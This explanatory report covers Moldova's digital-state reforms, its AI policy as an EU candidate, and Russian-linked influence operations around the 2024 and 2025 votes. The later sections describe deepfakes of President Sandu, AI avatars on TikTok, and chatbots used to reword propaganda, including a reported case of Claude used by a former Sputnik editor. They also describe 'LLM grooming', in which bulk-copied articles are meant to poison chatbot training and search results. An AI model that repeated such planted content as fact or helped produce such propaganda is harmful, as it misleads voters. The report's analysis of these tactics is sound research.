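# Moldova's digital and AI policy as an EU candidate facing AI-driven disinformation

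## Moldova's digital state and its EU candidacy, 2020 to 2024

Moldova is a country of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine. It applied to join the European Union in March 2022, and its government has since been rewriting its digital law on the EU's model, most recently with a first draft law on artificial intelligence in November 2026. Over the same years, Russian-linked groups have tried to turn Moldovan voters against the pro-European government. Much of that effort can be called an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway the public while hiding or misstating who is behind it. Some of it has used deepfakes, which are sound, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

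Romanian is the official language, but many Moldovans use Russian every day, and Russian-language media reach well beyond the ethnic Russian minority. Transnistria, a strip of land mostly east of the river Dniester, broke away in a short war in 1992. Russian troops are still there, and the government in the capital, Chișinău, does not control it. Gagauzia is an autonomous region in southern Moldova. Its people speak a Turkic language at home, mostly use Russian in public life, and vote heavily for parties friendly to Moscow.

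Maia Sandu, a former World Bank economist, won the presidency in November 2020, and the Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), which she had founded, won a majority in parliament in July 2021. Their most persistent opponent has been Ilan Shor, a businessman and politician at the centre of a 2014 fraud that took about a billion dollars from three Moldovan banks. Shor fled the country in 2019. A Moldovan court sentenced him in absentia to 15 years in prison in April 2023, and the Constitutional Court banned his party two months later. He has since worked from Moscow.

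Moldova applied to join the EU on 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. EU leaders granted it candidate status on 23 June 2022, and formal negotiations opened on 25 June 2024. A candidate must adopt and apply the acquis, the whole body of EU law, before it can join, and it can negotiate mainly over timing. The EU divides the acquis into 35 negotiating chapters by subject, and Chapter 10 covers digital policy and media. In each chapter, the candidate changes its laws, sets up bodies to enforce them and shows the European Commission that they work. Every member state must agree before a chapter closes. The EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk, is part of the acquis, so Moldova cannot join without applying it.

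Most of this is slow clerical work in which one delay causes the next. For example, the government's e-Governance Agency was due to finish a common method for putting public services online by early 2026, according to the Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization's progress report for 2025 (2026). The ministry postponed the deadline to the end of 2026 because the method had to match three national laws (on public services, data exchange and state information resources) that still needed aligning with the acquis. The ministry was also testing a generative AI tool to help write EU legislation into Moldovan law.

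### The strategy and its targets

The cabinet approved the Digital Transformation Strategy for 2023–2030 on 6 September 2023, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan government approves strategy on Moldova's digital transformation for 2023-2030* (2023), nine months before the accession talks opened. The strategy has six objectives: a digital society, a competitive information and communications technology (ICT) sector, an innovative digital economy, an efficient digital state, a safe digital environment, and a better image for Moldova as a "digital nation". The Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization's *Annual Implementation Report of the Republic of Moldova Digital Transformation Strategy 2023-2030* (2024) lists 62 sub-objectives and 33 indicators under these objectives.

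The ministry leads the digital transformation, and a National Digital Transformation Council, which first met in December 2023, coordinates it. The e-Governance Agency builds and runs most of the shared platforms, while a separate Agency for Cyber Security supervises the protection of critical networks. The Government of Moldova's *Programul de implementare, pentru anii 2025-2027, a Strategiei de transformare digitală* (2025) turns the strategy into tasks with deadlines. Each responsible body reports to the ministry by 25 February every year, and the ministry reports to the cabinet by 1 April. The programme is franker than most such papers and names the lack of central coordination as the largest barrier, ahead of old systems and staff shortages.

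The figures below come from *Strategia de Transformare Digitală a Republicii Moldova 2023*, a public page where the Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization tracks the strategy's indicators.

| Indicator | 2022 | 2024 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services available online | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Individuals' use of services that takes place online | no data | 40% | 65% |
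| Companies' use of services that takes place online | no data | 86% | 85% |
| Citizens with an active digital identity | 9% | 10% | 70% |
| Population with a 100 Mbps connection | 12% | 14% | 70% |
| ICT share of GDP | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Rank in the UN e-government index | 72 | 70 | 50 |
| Companies using AI | no data | no data | 50% |

More of Moldova's public services are available online for businesses than for citizens. By the end of 2025, 75.7% of services for businesses were online, which met a target in the EU's Growth Plan for Moldova, a package that ties money to reforms. The share for citizens was 57.7%, up from 54% in 2023 according to the implementation programme, which sets a target of 85% by 2027. To meet it, the government must add about 27 percentage points in two years, after adding fewer than four in the previous two. Logos-Pres' *Moldova names public service digitalization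 leaders* gives a later figure for both groups combined of 426 out of 629 services, or 67.7%.

In its first annual report, the ministry reported that 51.8% of people had a 100 Mbps connection in 2023 and counted this as a 2026 target already met. The later page has 14% for 2024. The two figures cannot be measuring the same thing, and the lower one is safer to use because the implementation programme also has 14% as its baseline. The AI target is for half of all companies to be using AI by 2030, but the ministry's table has no starting value, so nobody can tell from it whether the country is on course.

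International comparisons are mixed too. The digitalization ministry's 2025 report called Moldova a recognised regional leader. Moldova edged past Romania in the UN's 2024 index, but it came last in Europe in that year's E-Government Benchmark, the first to include it, with 32 points out of 100. That benchmark gives weight to how easy services are to use and whether they work across borders.

### How a request moves through the system

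Suppose a woman in Chișinău needs a new copy of her birth certificate, one of the civil-status documents the state put online in 2023. She starts at EVO, a phone app launched in June 2024 and a web portal launched in January 2026. The portal merged two older sites, the catalogue of public services and the citizen's personal account. She can check on each service's page whether she will need an electronic signature.

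She then logs in through MPass, a single sign-on service that has run since May 2012, according to the e-Governance Agency's *Authentication and Access Control Service*. She proves her identity once, using a signature stored on her phone or a USB stick, or the chip in her identity card, and MPass confirms it to every connected government system. Identity cards issued since 31 March 2025 carry a qualified signature, which is backed by a certificate from a supervised provider.

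If the application needs a signature, she signs it through MSign. Under a 2022 law, the electronic signature has the same legal value as a handwritten one, as EVO's *Electronic signature* explains.

If the office handling her request needs facts that another agency holds, it can query that agency's register through MConnect, the state's data-exchange layer, and spare her a trip to fetch a document. At the end of 2024 MConnect linked 144 state systems and 252 private ones and carried about 1.5 million successful queries a day; by 2026 the daily figure had passed 3.2 million, according to Radio Moldova's *EVO 2.0 unveiled for smarter public services*. A request for a birth certificate is most likely to stall at this step, though. The implementation programme acknowledged that the state had not fully digitised its civil-status and property records, so offices still repeat work and ask for documents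 that the state already has.

She pays any fee through MPay and receives official notices through MNotify. Since 2024 the app has also held digital versions of the identity card, driving licence and vehicle registration. These are legally equal to the originals, but at first institutions could check them only with another phone, which made them awkward to accept. EVO 2.0, which the agency presented in 2026, adds a digital identity wallet that follows the EU's design and lets a bank or public office verify a person inside its own system. Macdonald (2026) reported in *Moldova expands EVO digital ID wallet into banking* that four banks accepted EVO credentials by September. Document signing in the app itself is due in 2027.

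At the end of 2025 the digitalization ministry counted 169,692 downloads of the app and 66,733 active users, under 3% of the population. More people use the web services. In the first nine months of 2024, 176,855 individuals logged in to the old personal-account site, almost double the total for all of 2023. The main obstacle to wider use is the signature, for which there were 246,674 valid certificates in September 2024, most of them held by public employees who need one for work. Moldova has a very large diaspora, but its 41 embassies and consulates issued only 67 certificates in all of 2023. The government wants 45% of citizens to have an active digital identity by 2027.

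The agency's headline estimate is that digital public services saved people time worth 853 million lei, about 44 million euros, in 2025. According to Moldpres' *Digital public services generate savings of over 853 million lei in Moldova*, the agency estimated how many hours of travelling and queuing people avoided, and valued each hour at the average wage of about 91.5 lei. The total does not represent cash savings.

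Between 19 and 23 October 2026, attackers exploited weaknesses in government services that required no login, then used what they found to extract more data from connected systems. *Moldova investigates possible foreign involvement in major government cyberattack* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they made about 11 million requests and extracted information linked to some 750,000 identification numbers. The stolen data may include family ties, pensions, disability records, photographs and tax debts. Officials found no sign that anyone had altered the state's records, but they warned that fraudsters could use the data to pose as banks or public bodies. The warning matters because only 19% of respondents in an EU-funded survey knew what phishing was, although 61% rated their knowledge of online safety as good.

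The head of the e-Governance Agency resigned. Prime Minister Vasile Tofan told Euronews (2026) that he suspected a state actor, though by late October Moldova had not publicly blamed any country. By 16 November all services were running again except EVOSign, which stayed offline indefinitely, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Serviciile publice digitale, din nou funcționale* (2026). The government had described EVOSign, a login app that had signed up 15,450 people within months of its 2024 pilot, as the likely basis for wider adoption of digital identity.

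### Moldova IT Park

Moldova's private digital economy relies on one tax rule. Moldova Innovation Technology Park (Moldova IT Park), open since 2018, is a legal status, so companies can join without relocating. A resident company pays a single tax of 7% on turnover, with a minimum per employee, which replaces corporate income tax, income tax on wages and social contributions, among others. The state guarantees the rate until 2035. To qualify, a company must earn at least 70% of its sales revenue from activities listed in the law on IT parks. The list has grown and now includes call centres, so some of the park's expansion reflects wider eligibility. The government credited the longer list for the record number of new residents in 2024.

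The growth is still large. According to preliminary figures from the Moldova Innovation Technology Park (2026), its resident companies turned over 18.9 billion lei (about a billion dollars) in 2025, 24.3% more than the year before. The park counted 2,725 companies with 25,809 staff, whose pay averaged around 2,500 euros a month, the highest of any sector in the country. Exports came to 16.37 billion lei, or 88.5% of eligible sales. The park forecast much slower growth of 5 to 6% for 2026.

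The ICT sector, including telecoms, makes up a large share of Moldova's GDP, but official figures for that share differ. The digitalization ministry gave 8.4% in its progress report for 2025. In its report on the economy for the same year, it gave 7.5%, up from 4.9% in 2020, according to Rudenko's *IT and communications drive Moldova's economic growth in 2025*.

It is less clear that the park is also a base for building AI. Its largest activities by sales in 2025 were customer-oriented software development, data processing, call-centre work, IT consulting and software editing. Much of this is outsourcing, in which a client abroad specifies the work, usually owns the result, and pays for skilled labour at Moldovan wages. Outsiders asked by the research firm Emerging Europe named cost among the main strengths of Moldovan IT companies.

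Comparatively little of the work stays in the country. Local sales of IT products and services were 72 million euros in 2023, against 580 million dollars of computer-service exports. (The government's programme has exports growing 7.34-fold since 2018, well ahead of local sales. Its own table makes it 3.75-fold, about the same pace as at home. The gap in size is real; the widening gap is not.)

An industry like this produces engineers who can fit an existing AI model into a client's system, which is probably what most Moldovan companies will need. Developing models takes research staff, computing power, data, and investors who can wait, and Moldova is short of most of these. Spending on research and development was 0.22% of GDP in 2023, and public institutions accounted for more than four-fifths of it. Domestic applicants filed 30 patent applications that year, compared with over 200 a year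 in the mid-1990s. Eleven start-ups raised a total of around 15 million dollars in private money, mostly from abroad. The government's own cloud, MCloud, could not keep up with demand from public bodies. Schools had 211 vacancies for mathematics teachers, and there were five graduates to fill them.

Outside help could ease some of this. Moldova joined the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund, in February 2024 and can compete for its AI money while paying 5% of the usual contribution. The government is also planning a national AI programme and a Moldova AI Hub. Radio Moldova's *AI and data protection* reported in April 2026 that Alexandru Gozun, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Moldova, argued that the country should leave room to produce AI tools and not only consume them. In the same broadcast, Eugen Osmochescu, the minister for digitalization, said that Moldova, like every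 other country, lacked the workforce for AI. The ministry's own most visible AI project, a chatbot to guide people through public services on EVO, was due to reach its pilot stage in the third quarter of 2025, but this has been pushed back to the end of 2026.

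## The 2024 referendum and presidential election, and the state's defences

By the end of 2023, the government still had no public AI service, but Facebook pages tied to Ilan Shor were already using AI to make false videos of President Maia Sandu. Balkan Insight's *Moldova Dismisses Deepfake Video Targeting President Sandu* (2023) dates two of them to 3 November, two days before local elections. In these videos, Sandu seemed to announce her resignation and urge people to vote for a party affiliated with Shor.

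### The Sandu deepfakes

One of the clearest cases of AI use in this period is a clip from that month that imitated a news bulletin on the public channel Moldova 1. In it, a real newsreader seemed to introduce a message from President Sandu. Radio Moldova's *A new deepfake with Maia Sandu on social networks* reports that the clip's makers filmed a woman in black with her head covered, then replaced her face and voice with Sandu's.

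A Facebook page called Friendly Moldova paid 2,000 to 2,500 euros to run the clip as an advertisement, and over a million Facebook and Instagram users saw it, which works out to about a quarter of a cent each. The page had started in May 2023 under a name that referred to science fiction and fantasy. Hive Mind's *NATO as the Scarecrow* reports over 400,000 views for a video from the same page and attributes its success to paid promotion. Journalists at the fact-checking site Stopfals took up the case, and the president's office asked Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove the clip.

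The best-known fake appeared on 29 December 2023, when a Telegram channel named "Sandu Oficial" posted a grainy video of the president appearing to mock the poor and forbid people to gather rose hips, which Moldovans use for a winter tea. Many Moldovans remember relatives foraging for food in Soviet times, as Moldova Live's *Moldova struggles to break free from the grip of Russia's AI-fueled disinformation* explains, so a ban would have upset them. Channels with a Russian-speaking audience shared the video, and it soon reached Facebook. The president's office denounced it the same day. Sandu also responded in a post, quoted by Radio Moldova, saying that people in the villages were telling her about the supposed ban.

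It is less certain how much AI was used in this one. The president's office called it a deepfake, but DFRLab's *Why Moldova is a make-or-break moment to combat Russian interference* (2024) describes an actress who closely resembled Sandu. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.) They may both be right, since a face swap requires footage of a real person, but none of these accounts includes a forensic test. Fortune (2024) reported that Moldovan officials blamed the Russian government for the fakes. The public evidence links the November clips only to pages that promoted Shor.

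Another smear from the same months used real actors rather than AI. In September 2023 a TikTok account posted an "urgent appeal" to Sandu from Hollywood actors, including Lindsay Lohan and Dolph Lundgren. According to DFRLab's *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova's president* (2024), someone had hired them through Cameo, a site that sells personalised video greetings, and they did not know what they were taking part in.

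### The campaign of autumn 2024

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted for a president and, on a separate ballot, on whether to write EU membership into the constitution as a goal. AI played a smaller part in this campaign than the earlier videos might suggest. Operation Overload, a Russia-linked influence operation that imitates news outlets, had not yet targeted Moldova. *Russia's Latest Target* (Maitland, Roache and Lee, 2025) counted 39 false claims from the operation in three months of 2025 and none in all of 2024.

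Much of the deception in 2024 was plain forgery. From early August, a group sent Moldovan officials and teachers emails that seemed to come from EU bodies or Moldovan ministries. Check Point Research's *Operation MiddleFloor* (2024) found that the senders registered lookalike web domains, ran their own mail servers and attached fake official documents. One document told civil servants that EU membership would oblige them to pass an English exam, and recommended flying the LGBT flag on 12 days a year. Another ordered employers to fill at least 30% of their jobs with migrants. Some documents led to online forms, where a script sent the victim's answers, IP address and browser details to a Telegram bot. Check Point Research thought the group might want this information for later hacking.

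The evidence suggests that the senders did not use AI. An email in English referred to "toilets for the middle floor", a mistranslation of a Russian phrase for gender-neutral toilets (the Russian word *pol* means both "sex" and "floor"). A 2024 language model would probably have translated the phrase correctly. The senders also gave an energy ministry official the wrong job title, and two of their PDFs had the language set to Russian.

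DFRLab's *Malign interference in Moldova ahead of presidential election and European referendum* (2024) lists some of the same letters and several others. Forgers posing as the EU Partnership Mission, which advises Moldova's security services, sent one dated 4 October to people in those services. It claimed that men aged 18 to 45 would have to join an EU corps in Ukraine. The institutions the forgers impersonated exposed all of these letters. DFRLab knew of no public evidence linking the forgers to Shor.

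Shor's network also bought advertising. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook ad campaign spreads anti-EU messages* (2024) had found Facebook pages posing as neutral news outlets and buying anti-EU ads by July. Meta had blocked Shor's own pages in June because US sanctions forbid it to do business with him. Between 8 September and 7 October it blocked another 22 pages, which had run ads worth 36,500 euros in that period. This was a large sum by local standards, as the two parties registered to campaign for "no" reported spending about 66,000 euros in all, according to *Republic of Moldova, Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Reset Tech's *Profiting from Propaganda* (2024) found that Meta let most of the network's ads run until their budgets ran out. Many of the ads led to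 Shor's own videos, and DFRLab reported no sign of AI in them.

Other sponsored posts announced that a concert was "banned". The accounts behind them posed as Ukrainians and portrayed the Moldovan government as a censor, according to DFRLab's *Mysterious cross-border influence campaign sparks election controversy in Moldova* (2024). Such a tactic requires a false identity and an advertising budget, but not AI.

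Meta suspected the use of AI in one network, run mainly from Transnistria, that posed as about a dozen invented Russian-language news brands. Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* (2024) lists seven Facebook accounts, 23 pages, one group and 20 Instagram accounts. Some accounts had profile photographs that probably came from a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. Meta noted no other use of AI. The Instagram accounts had around 335,000 followers, but the vast majority were outside Moldova, which suggests that the operators had paid for them.

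DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025) identified a larger network of 4,484 coordinated accounts, which posted 15,284 comments under posts by news organisations and public institutions between October 2024 and March 2025. The accounts were most active in December, after the votes, when Moldova was in an energy crisis. Names unusual in Moldova, such as "Toni Ozminkowski", helped to expose the accounts, but they don't show whether people or software wrote the comments.

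### Shor's payments to voters

On 29 September Shor launched a Telegram bot called "Stop EU" to recruit paid "ambassadors" against the referendum. According to DFRLab, recruits earned 500 lei (about 28 dollars) for registering and 2,000 for "minimal tasks". They could earn a 5,000-lei bonus if most voters at their polling station rejected EU membership and backed Shor's candidate, whom he had not yet named. They also earned 150 lei per Facebook post, for up to ten posts a month.

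New recruits gave their phone number and location, photographed an identity document and scanned their face. A few days later they were told about an account in their name at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under international sanctions. The bot was a scripted form, and nothing in DFRLab's description suggests it used a language model. The face scan may have used AI, but only to verify recruits' identities.

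Telegram blocked 95 related bots and 15 channels on 10 October. "Stop EU" stayed online, and the organisers directed people to it from the blocked bots, which increased its users from 16,000 to over 20,000. Shor claimed it had 800,000 users.

On 3 October, Moldova's police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, said that 130,000 people had received more than 15 million dollars from Russia in September alone. By 26 October, the police estimated the total for September and October at 39 million dollars. They described a network of 130 leaders and more than 50,000 activists, and said that over 80,000 people had received between 800 and 1,500 lei (41 to 77 euros) to vote as instructed. Together, the activists and paid voters roughly match the police chief's figure of 130,000, which is about one in twelve of those who voted on 20 October.

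These figures come from the police, and the courts had tested few of them. In late November the Constitutional Court noted that 74 people were under investigation. On 7 October, before the vote, the Central Election Commission said it could not act because the police had sent it no names or concrete evidence of illegal financing.

### Did interference nearly decide the referendum?

ODIHR gives the official results. The first round of the presidential election had 11 candidates, and the table has only the top two.

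| Vote | Choice | Votes | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 20 October | Yes | 749,719 | 50.35% |
| Referendum, 20 October | No | 739,155 | 49.65% |
| President, 20 October | Maia Sandu | 656,852 | 42.49% |
| President, 20 October | Alexandr Stoianoglo | 401,215 | 25.95% |
| President, 3 November | Maia Sandu | 930,139 | 55.35% |
| President, 3 November | Alexandr Stoianoglo | 750,430 | 44.65% |

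Stoianoglo, a former prosecutor general, was the Party of Socialists' candidate. Voters abroad decided the run-off for Sandu, casting one in five votes and giving her 83% of theirs, according to Bryjka (2024) in *Russian Interference Nearly Overwhelmed Moldovan Presidential Election-Referendum Vote*.

The referendum was close enough for the wording of the law to matter. The Electoral Code requires a majority of the voters who took part, and "yes" had only 48.96% if the 42,518 invalid ballots are included. The Constitutional Court counted only valid votes and certified the result on 31 October, with two judges dissenting.

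Bryjka takes the margin of 10,564 votes to mean that Russia came close to achieving at least one of its goals. The numbers partly support this. If 5,282 people had switched from "yes" to "no", the vote would have been tied, and the police counted about fifteen times that many paid voters. A somewhat larger or better-run scheme could plausibly have changed the result.

It is much harder to show that interference was what made the vote close. For that, one would have to know how the paid voters would have voted without the money. Shor's group had been sending money since the spring to southern areas such as Gagauzia, where many people would have voted "no" for free, and there a payment may have done little more than get them to the polling station. Others may have taken the money and voted as they liked, since the ballot was secret. (The police did record 32 cases of people photographing their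 ballots on 20 October, which is one way to prove to a buyer that he got what he paid for.)

Police reported that parties in Shor's Victory bloc had given undeclared financial support to two candidates, Victoria Furtună and Vasile Tarlev, who together won 118,094 votes in the first round. As a rough check, that total is compatible with a scheme of the size the police described, but it also includes votes from people who genuinely preferred those candidates.

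The 50.35% vote in favour was well below the almost two-thirds of Moldovans who had supported closer ties with the EU in earlier polls. Closer ties are a milder proposition than a constitutional amendment, however, and the referendum was held on the same day as a presidential election in which voters were judging Sandu's record. The state also pushed hard for a "yes" vote. The government spent an estimated 515,000 euros on a campaign about the benefits of membership, which ODIHR found did not explain the referendum options objectively. Thirteen registered parties supported "yes" and two supported "no".

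The payments probably narrowed the result, and they would not have had to change many votes to reduce the "yes" lead by more than its final margin. The effect of the forged letters and fake videos cannot be estimated in a comparable way.

ODIHR concluded that illicit foreign interference and "active disinformation efforts" had affected the integrity of the vote. False or manipulative stories about joining the EU were widespread on Telegram, TikTok and Facebook, and the platforms did little about them. Common themes were the war spreading to Moldova, foreigners buying up farmland and a ban on the Moldovan church under the Moscow patriarchate. ODIHR heard much less about such content before the run-off, until several fake emails circulated on the last day of the campaign. It still judged that contestants had campaigned freely overall and that election administration was professional. Moldova's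 Civic Coalition for Free and Fair Elections called the votes "only partially free and partially fair". The Constitutional Court described vote-buying on an "unprecedented scale", but upheld Sandu's election because it found no violations that had affected the result.

### The state's defences

Parliament created the Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation (the StratCom Centre) by Law 242 of July 2023. Ana Revenco, a former interior minister, became its head that October. The Centre coordinates public communication across the state and analyses hostile campaigns. Other bodies hold the coercive powers. The Security and Information Service can have websites blocked, and the Audiovisual Council can punish broadcasters.

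StratCom's *Divizare Deligitimare Discreditare* (2026) sorts pro-Russian messages by four aims: dividing society, delegitimising democratic institutions, discrediting pro-Western figures and promoting Russian influence. It applies the scheme to the 2024 referendum, both rounds of the presidential election and the energy crisis that followed. Sorting messages this way can help officials recognise the next campaign early, but it does not measure how many voters believed them.

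EU governments set up the civilian EU Partnership Mission in spring 2023. It advises Moldovan institutions on crisis management, cybersecurity and foreign information manipulation, and has no powers over media or police. EU governments have extended its mandate to May 2027.

Moldova had little power over the platforms. In September 2024 TikTok, Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to work with fact-checkers and civil society groups on faster responses. Telegram did not join, but it blocked Shor's channels the following month at the request of Moldovan investigators. The agreement resembled one the companies had made for the European Parliament election under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but in Moldova it was not binding. In DFRLab's analysis, Mark Scott called it at best a policymaking "fudge" that left too much to non-profit groups.

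The state had more power over websites and broadcasters, and the objections were strongest there. On 25 September the security service asked internet providers to block the site of "Nu Acum" ("Not Now"), a campaign against EU integration. Meta and X also blocked Nu Acum's accounts, but it continued on Telegram and pro-Russian sites. The service blocked ten websites in total during the election campaign.

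The state had acted against television first. A government emergency commission suspended six channels in December 2022 and six more in October 2023, just before the local elections. Amendments in early 2024 allowed licences to be suspended without a court decision. Media organisations protested at this and at the lack of public consultation, and opposition politicians called the suspensions excessive. The government replied that Moldova faced a "hybrid war" from abroad and that the stations' content and ownership threatened national security.

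Most of the people ODIHR interviewed accepted that argument, but some said the authorities had not always based licence withdrawals on unlawful content. Before the 2024 votes, the Audiovisual Council had sanctioned only two television stations under the 2022 ban on disinformation, so that ban cannot explain most of the closures. Some interviewees also thought that pro-EU outlets were censoring themselves to avoid harming the country's chances of accession. Since 2021 parliament has been able to remove the Council's members by rejecting its annual report, and ODIHR asked Moldova to end this political control.

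Broadcasters need licences and must disclose their owners, but ODIHR found online media largely unregulated, even though they and social networks had become the most popular sources of political news. The Sandu deepfakes had spread online, and Balkan Insight noted that in December 2023 Moldova had neither a law nor a national strategy on AI. It signed the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, only six weeks before the referendum.

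## AI in the September 2025 parliamentary election

Moldovans elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025, eleven months after the referendum. Parliament chooses the government, so a defeat for PAS could have stalled the accession talks. Russian-linked operators used AI more than they had in 2024. They used it to imitate an official's voice, generate presenters for short videos, and write and translate articles and posts. One network may also have tried to influence chatbots' answers. But several of the efforts with the widest reach still depended on forged documents, advertising and paid people.

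### A fake denial by a real spokesman

Operation Overload, which had ignored Moldova in 2024, was targeting Sandu by April 2025. *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes how the operation started with invented investigations. One video claimed that $79 million had been found in cryptocurrency wallets belonging to Sandu's aides. Another cited made-up research attributed to Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. A third imitated the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and claimed that a former anti-corruption prosecutor was about to send incriminating material to 300 European media outlets.

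From 8 July the operators who had written these investigations released videos in which the government's spokesman, Daniel Vodă, seemed to rebut them. They added AI-generated speech to real press footage of him. Viewers who had missed the original stories would hear of them through an apparent official denial, and might conclude that the government was worried. Those who had already seen the stories would get apparent proof that they were serious enough to need an answer.

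Putting fake audio over real footage of a government spokesman is also less work than the face swap in the 2023 fake news bulletin, because only the sound has to be new. A spokesman often appears on camera, so footage and voice samples are easy to find.

Overload's videos often appeared first on Russian Telegram channels. Automated accounts then shared them on a larger social network and posted them in replies to journalists and fact-checkers. The operators began using TikTok in late May. They also emailed their material to people who might investigate it, including Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins.

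Much of the operation's other content required only image-editing software. It included a fake Vogue cover about Sandu's wardrobe, an invented graph of her approval rating, and photographs with graffiti added. The graffiti showed the president under a guillotine or in an electric chair, beside the date 1 June 2025.

### AI presenters on TikTok

Operation Undercut, which Recorded Future attributes to the Russian company Social Design Agency, published videos predicting a rigged election, war with Russia and economic ruin on the way to the EU. Some of the videos had narrators called Elena, Aisha and Marcus, who were probably stock AI avatars from VEED, an online video tool. Recorded Future found at least four of the operation's TikTok accounts, which posed as Moldovans or other Romanian speakers, such as "Bella Popescu", supposedly a photographer and film editor.

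Undercut was clumsier on another social network, where it had about 70 accounts. The accounts posted in Romanian under Indian and Bangladeshi names until the platform suspended them, and their replacements had Western names. Their posts regularly passed 100 views but rarely went far beyond the network. The TikTok videos often got thousands of views, and one calling on Sandu to resign got over 113,000. That is a noticeable number for a country where TikTok's advertising tools listed about 1.18 million adult users at the time, although some of the views may have been repeats or come from abroad.

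### AI as a writing aid

A much larger network paid ordinary Moldovans to post. In *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*, Marocico and Mirodan (2025) report that an undercover BBC journalist and 34 other recruits attended secret online seminars and had to pass tests. A coordinator then offered the journalist 3,000 lei (170 dollars) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook. The money would come through Promsvyazbank, the Russian bank that Shor's network had used in 2024. The organisers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them not to use too much AI because posts should feel "organic".

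DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) draws on its own data and an undercover investigation by the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă to show how the work was organised. Russian-speaking "curators" set tasks through Telegram bots, held audio calls every evening at eight, and collected links to finished posts to calculate pay. Recruits had to put the messages in their own words but copy the hashtags exactly. Some hashtags were deliberately misspelled, which helped the curators track how far a campaign had spread.

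A chatbot is well suited to this because it can reword one message in many ways. But neither the BBC nor DFRLab reported how many of the posts came from ChatGPT, and the network could have worked without it, since it already had people, accounts, instructions and money.

The BBC linked at least 90 TikTok accounts to the network, with more than 23 million views since January. DFRLab collected data on 253 accounts, whose 28,708 posts had over 55 million views, an average of roughly 1,900 per post. The BBC article attributes the 55 million views to TikTok alone, but DFRLab's count also covers Facebook and Instagram. Recruits were told to like and share one another's posts, so some of the views came from the network itself.

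The coordinator also offered 200 lei an hour to people who would conduct an unofficial poll in Chișinău. Interviewers learned how to sway the people they questioned, and secretly recorded those who supported the pro-Russian opposition. The organisers could then use the answers and recordings to argue that a PAS victory was fraudulent. Moldova's police chief told the BBC that Shor's campaign had moved from money in 2024 to disinformation in 2025, but this network paid people to spread disinformation.

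In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had banned four accounts whose users were producing content for Russian state media (case GTG-24015). One user, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated them, which made a single story look as if several sources had confirmed it.

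Anthropic added that before the election the same person "amplified" fabricated and defamatory claims about Sandu. Some headlines went further, including Europa Liberă Moldova's *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit Claude*, which said the editor had used the model to fabricate information about her. Colun (2026), in *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit inteligența artificială*, kept to "amplify". The difference matters because rewriting a lie that is already circulating requires much less of a model than inventing one.

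Anthropic found one published post that matched Claude's output exactly, and it had about 2,090 views. RIA Novosti also ran headlines that differed slightly from Claude's wording. Anthropic could not determine how much of these outlets' output had passed through Claude, and outsiders cannot easily check its account because they have no access to the prompts. By that account, Claude let one employee of an established newsroom produce much more for the newsroom's existing audience.

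### Pravda Moldova and chatbot answers

The Pravda Moldova website had almost no readers. By one estimate, it received 86 visits in April 2025, and its Telegram channel had 19 subscribers. Yet the site had published more than 151,000 articles, all copied automatically from Russian state media, official press releases and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. It belongs to Portal Kombat, a network of similar sites aimed at many countries.

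One explanation for so much text with so few readers is that it is meant for AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, calls this "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text from the web, so articles copied in bulk may end up in the training data. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. If a question concerns a topic few outlets cover, such as local politics in Moldova, the copied articles could be among the results.

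Wikipedia also links to the network's sites. DFRLab and the research group CheckFirst counted 1,907 such links in 44 languages, though few concerned Moldova. Recorded Future cites research that found the network affecting chatbots' answers, but it presents no test of what chatbots told Moldovans about this election. Such influence is a plausible risk for Moldova, with little local evidence so far. A useful test would ask several chatbots the same questions in Romanian and Russian and check the sources of their answers.

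### Operations that did not need AI

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, founded in 2021 by the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, presents itself as a human rights group. On 1 July 2025 it published a "secret decree" in which President Sandu supposedly allowed the police to kill citizens without punishment. Recorded Future found no such decree on the president's website, and the document had an off-centre header and a misaligned article, so it was very likely a forgery. Earlier articles had falsely accused Sandu of trafficking Ukrainian orphans and making billions from drugs and weapons.

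Pro-Kremlin influencers spread the foundation's claims, and each got hundreds of thousands of views. The foundation works closely with another operation, CopyCop, which has used language models elsewhere, but Recorded Future identified no AI in the Moldovan articles. The BBC's reporter later received instructions to post about child trafficking too, but the shared theme does not prove that the foundation coordinated with the group that gave those instructions.

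Moldova24, an online television channel for Russian speakers, relied on advertising. By August 2025, its Facebook and Instagram ads had been shown at least six million times since June, and most had cost less than 100 euros each. Recorded Future traced the channel's websites to servers that had hosted content from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Silent Push (2025), a cybersecurity company, found that a group of Moldovan disinformation sites shared unusual code with Absatz, a Russian news site launched in 2022, and attributed the group to Operation Overload. That attribution is doubtful because one of the two servers Silent Push listed is the one that Recorded Future had connected to Moldova24.

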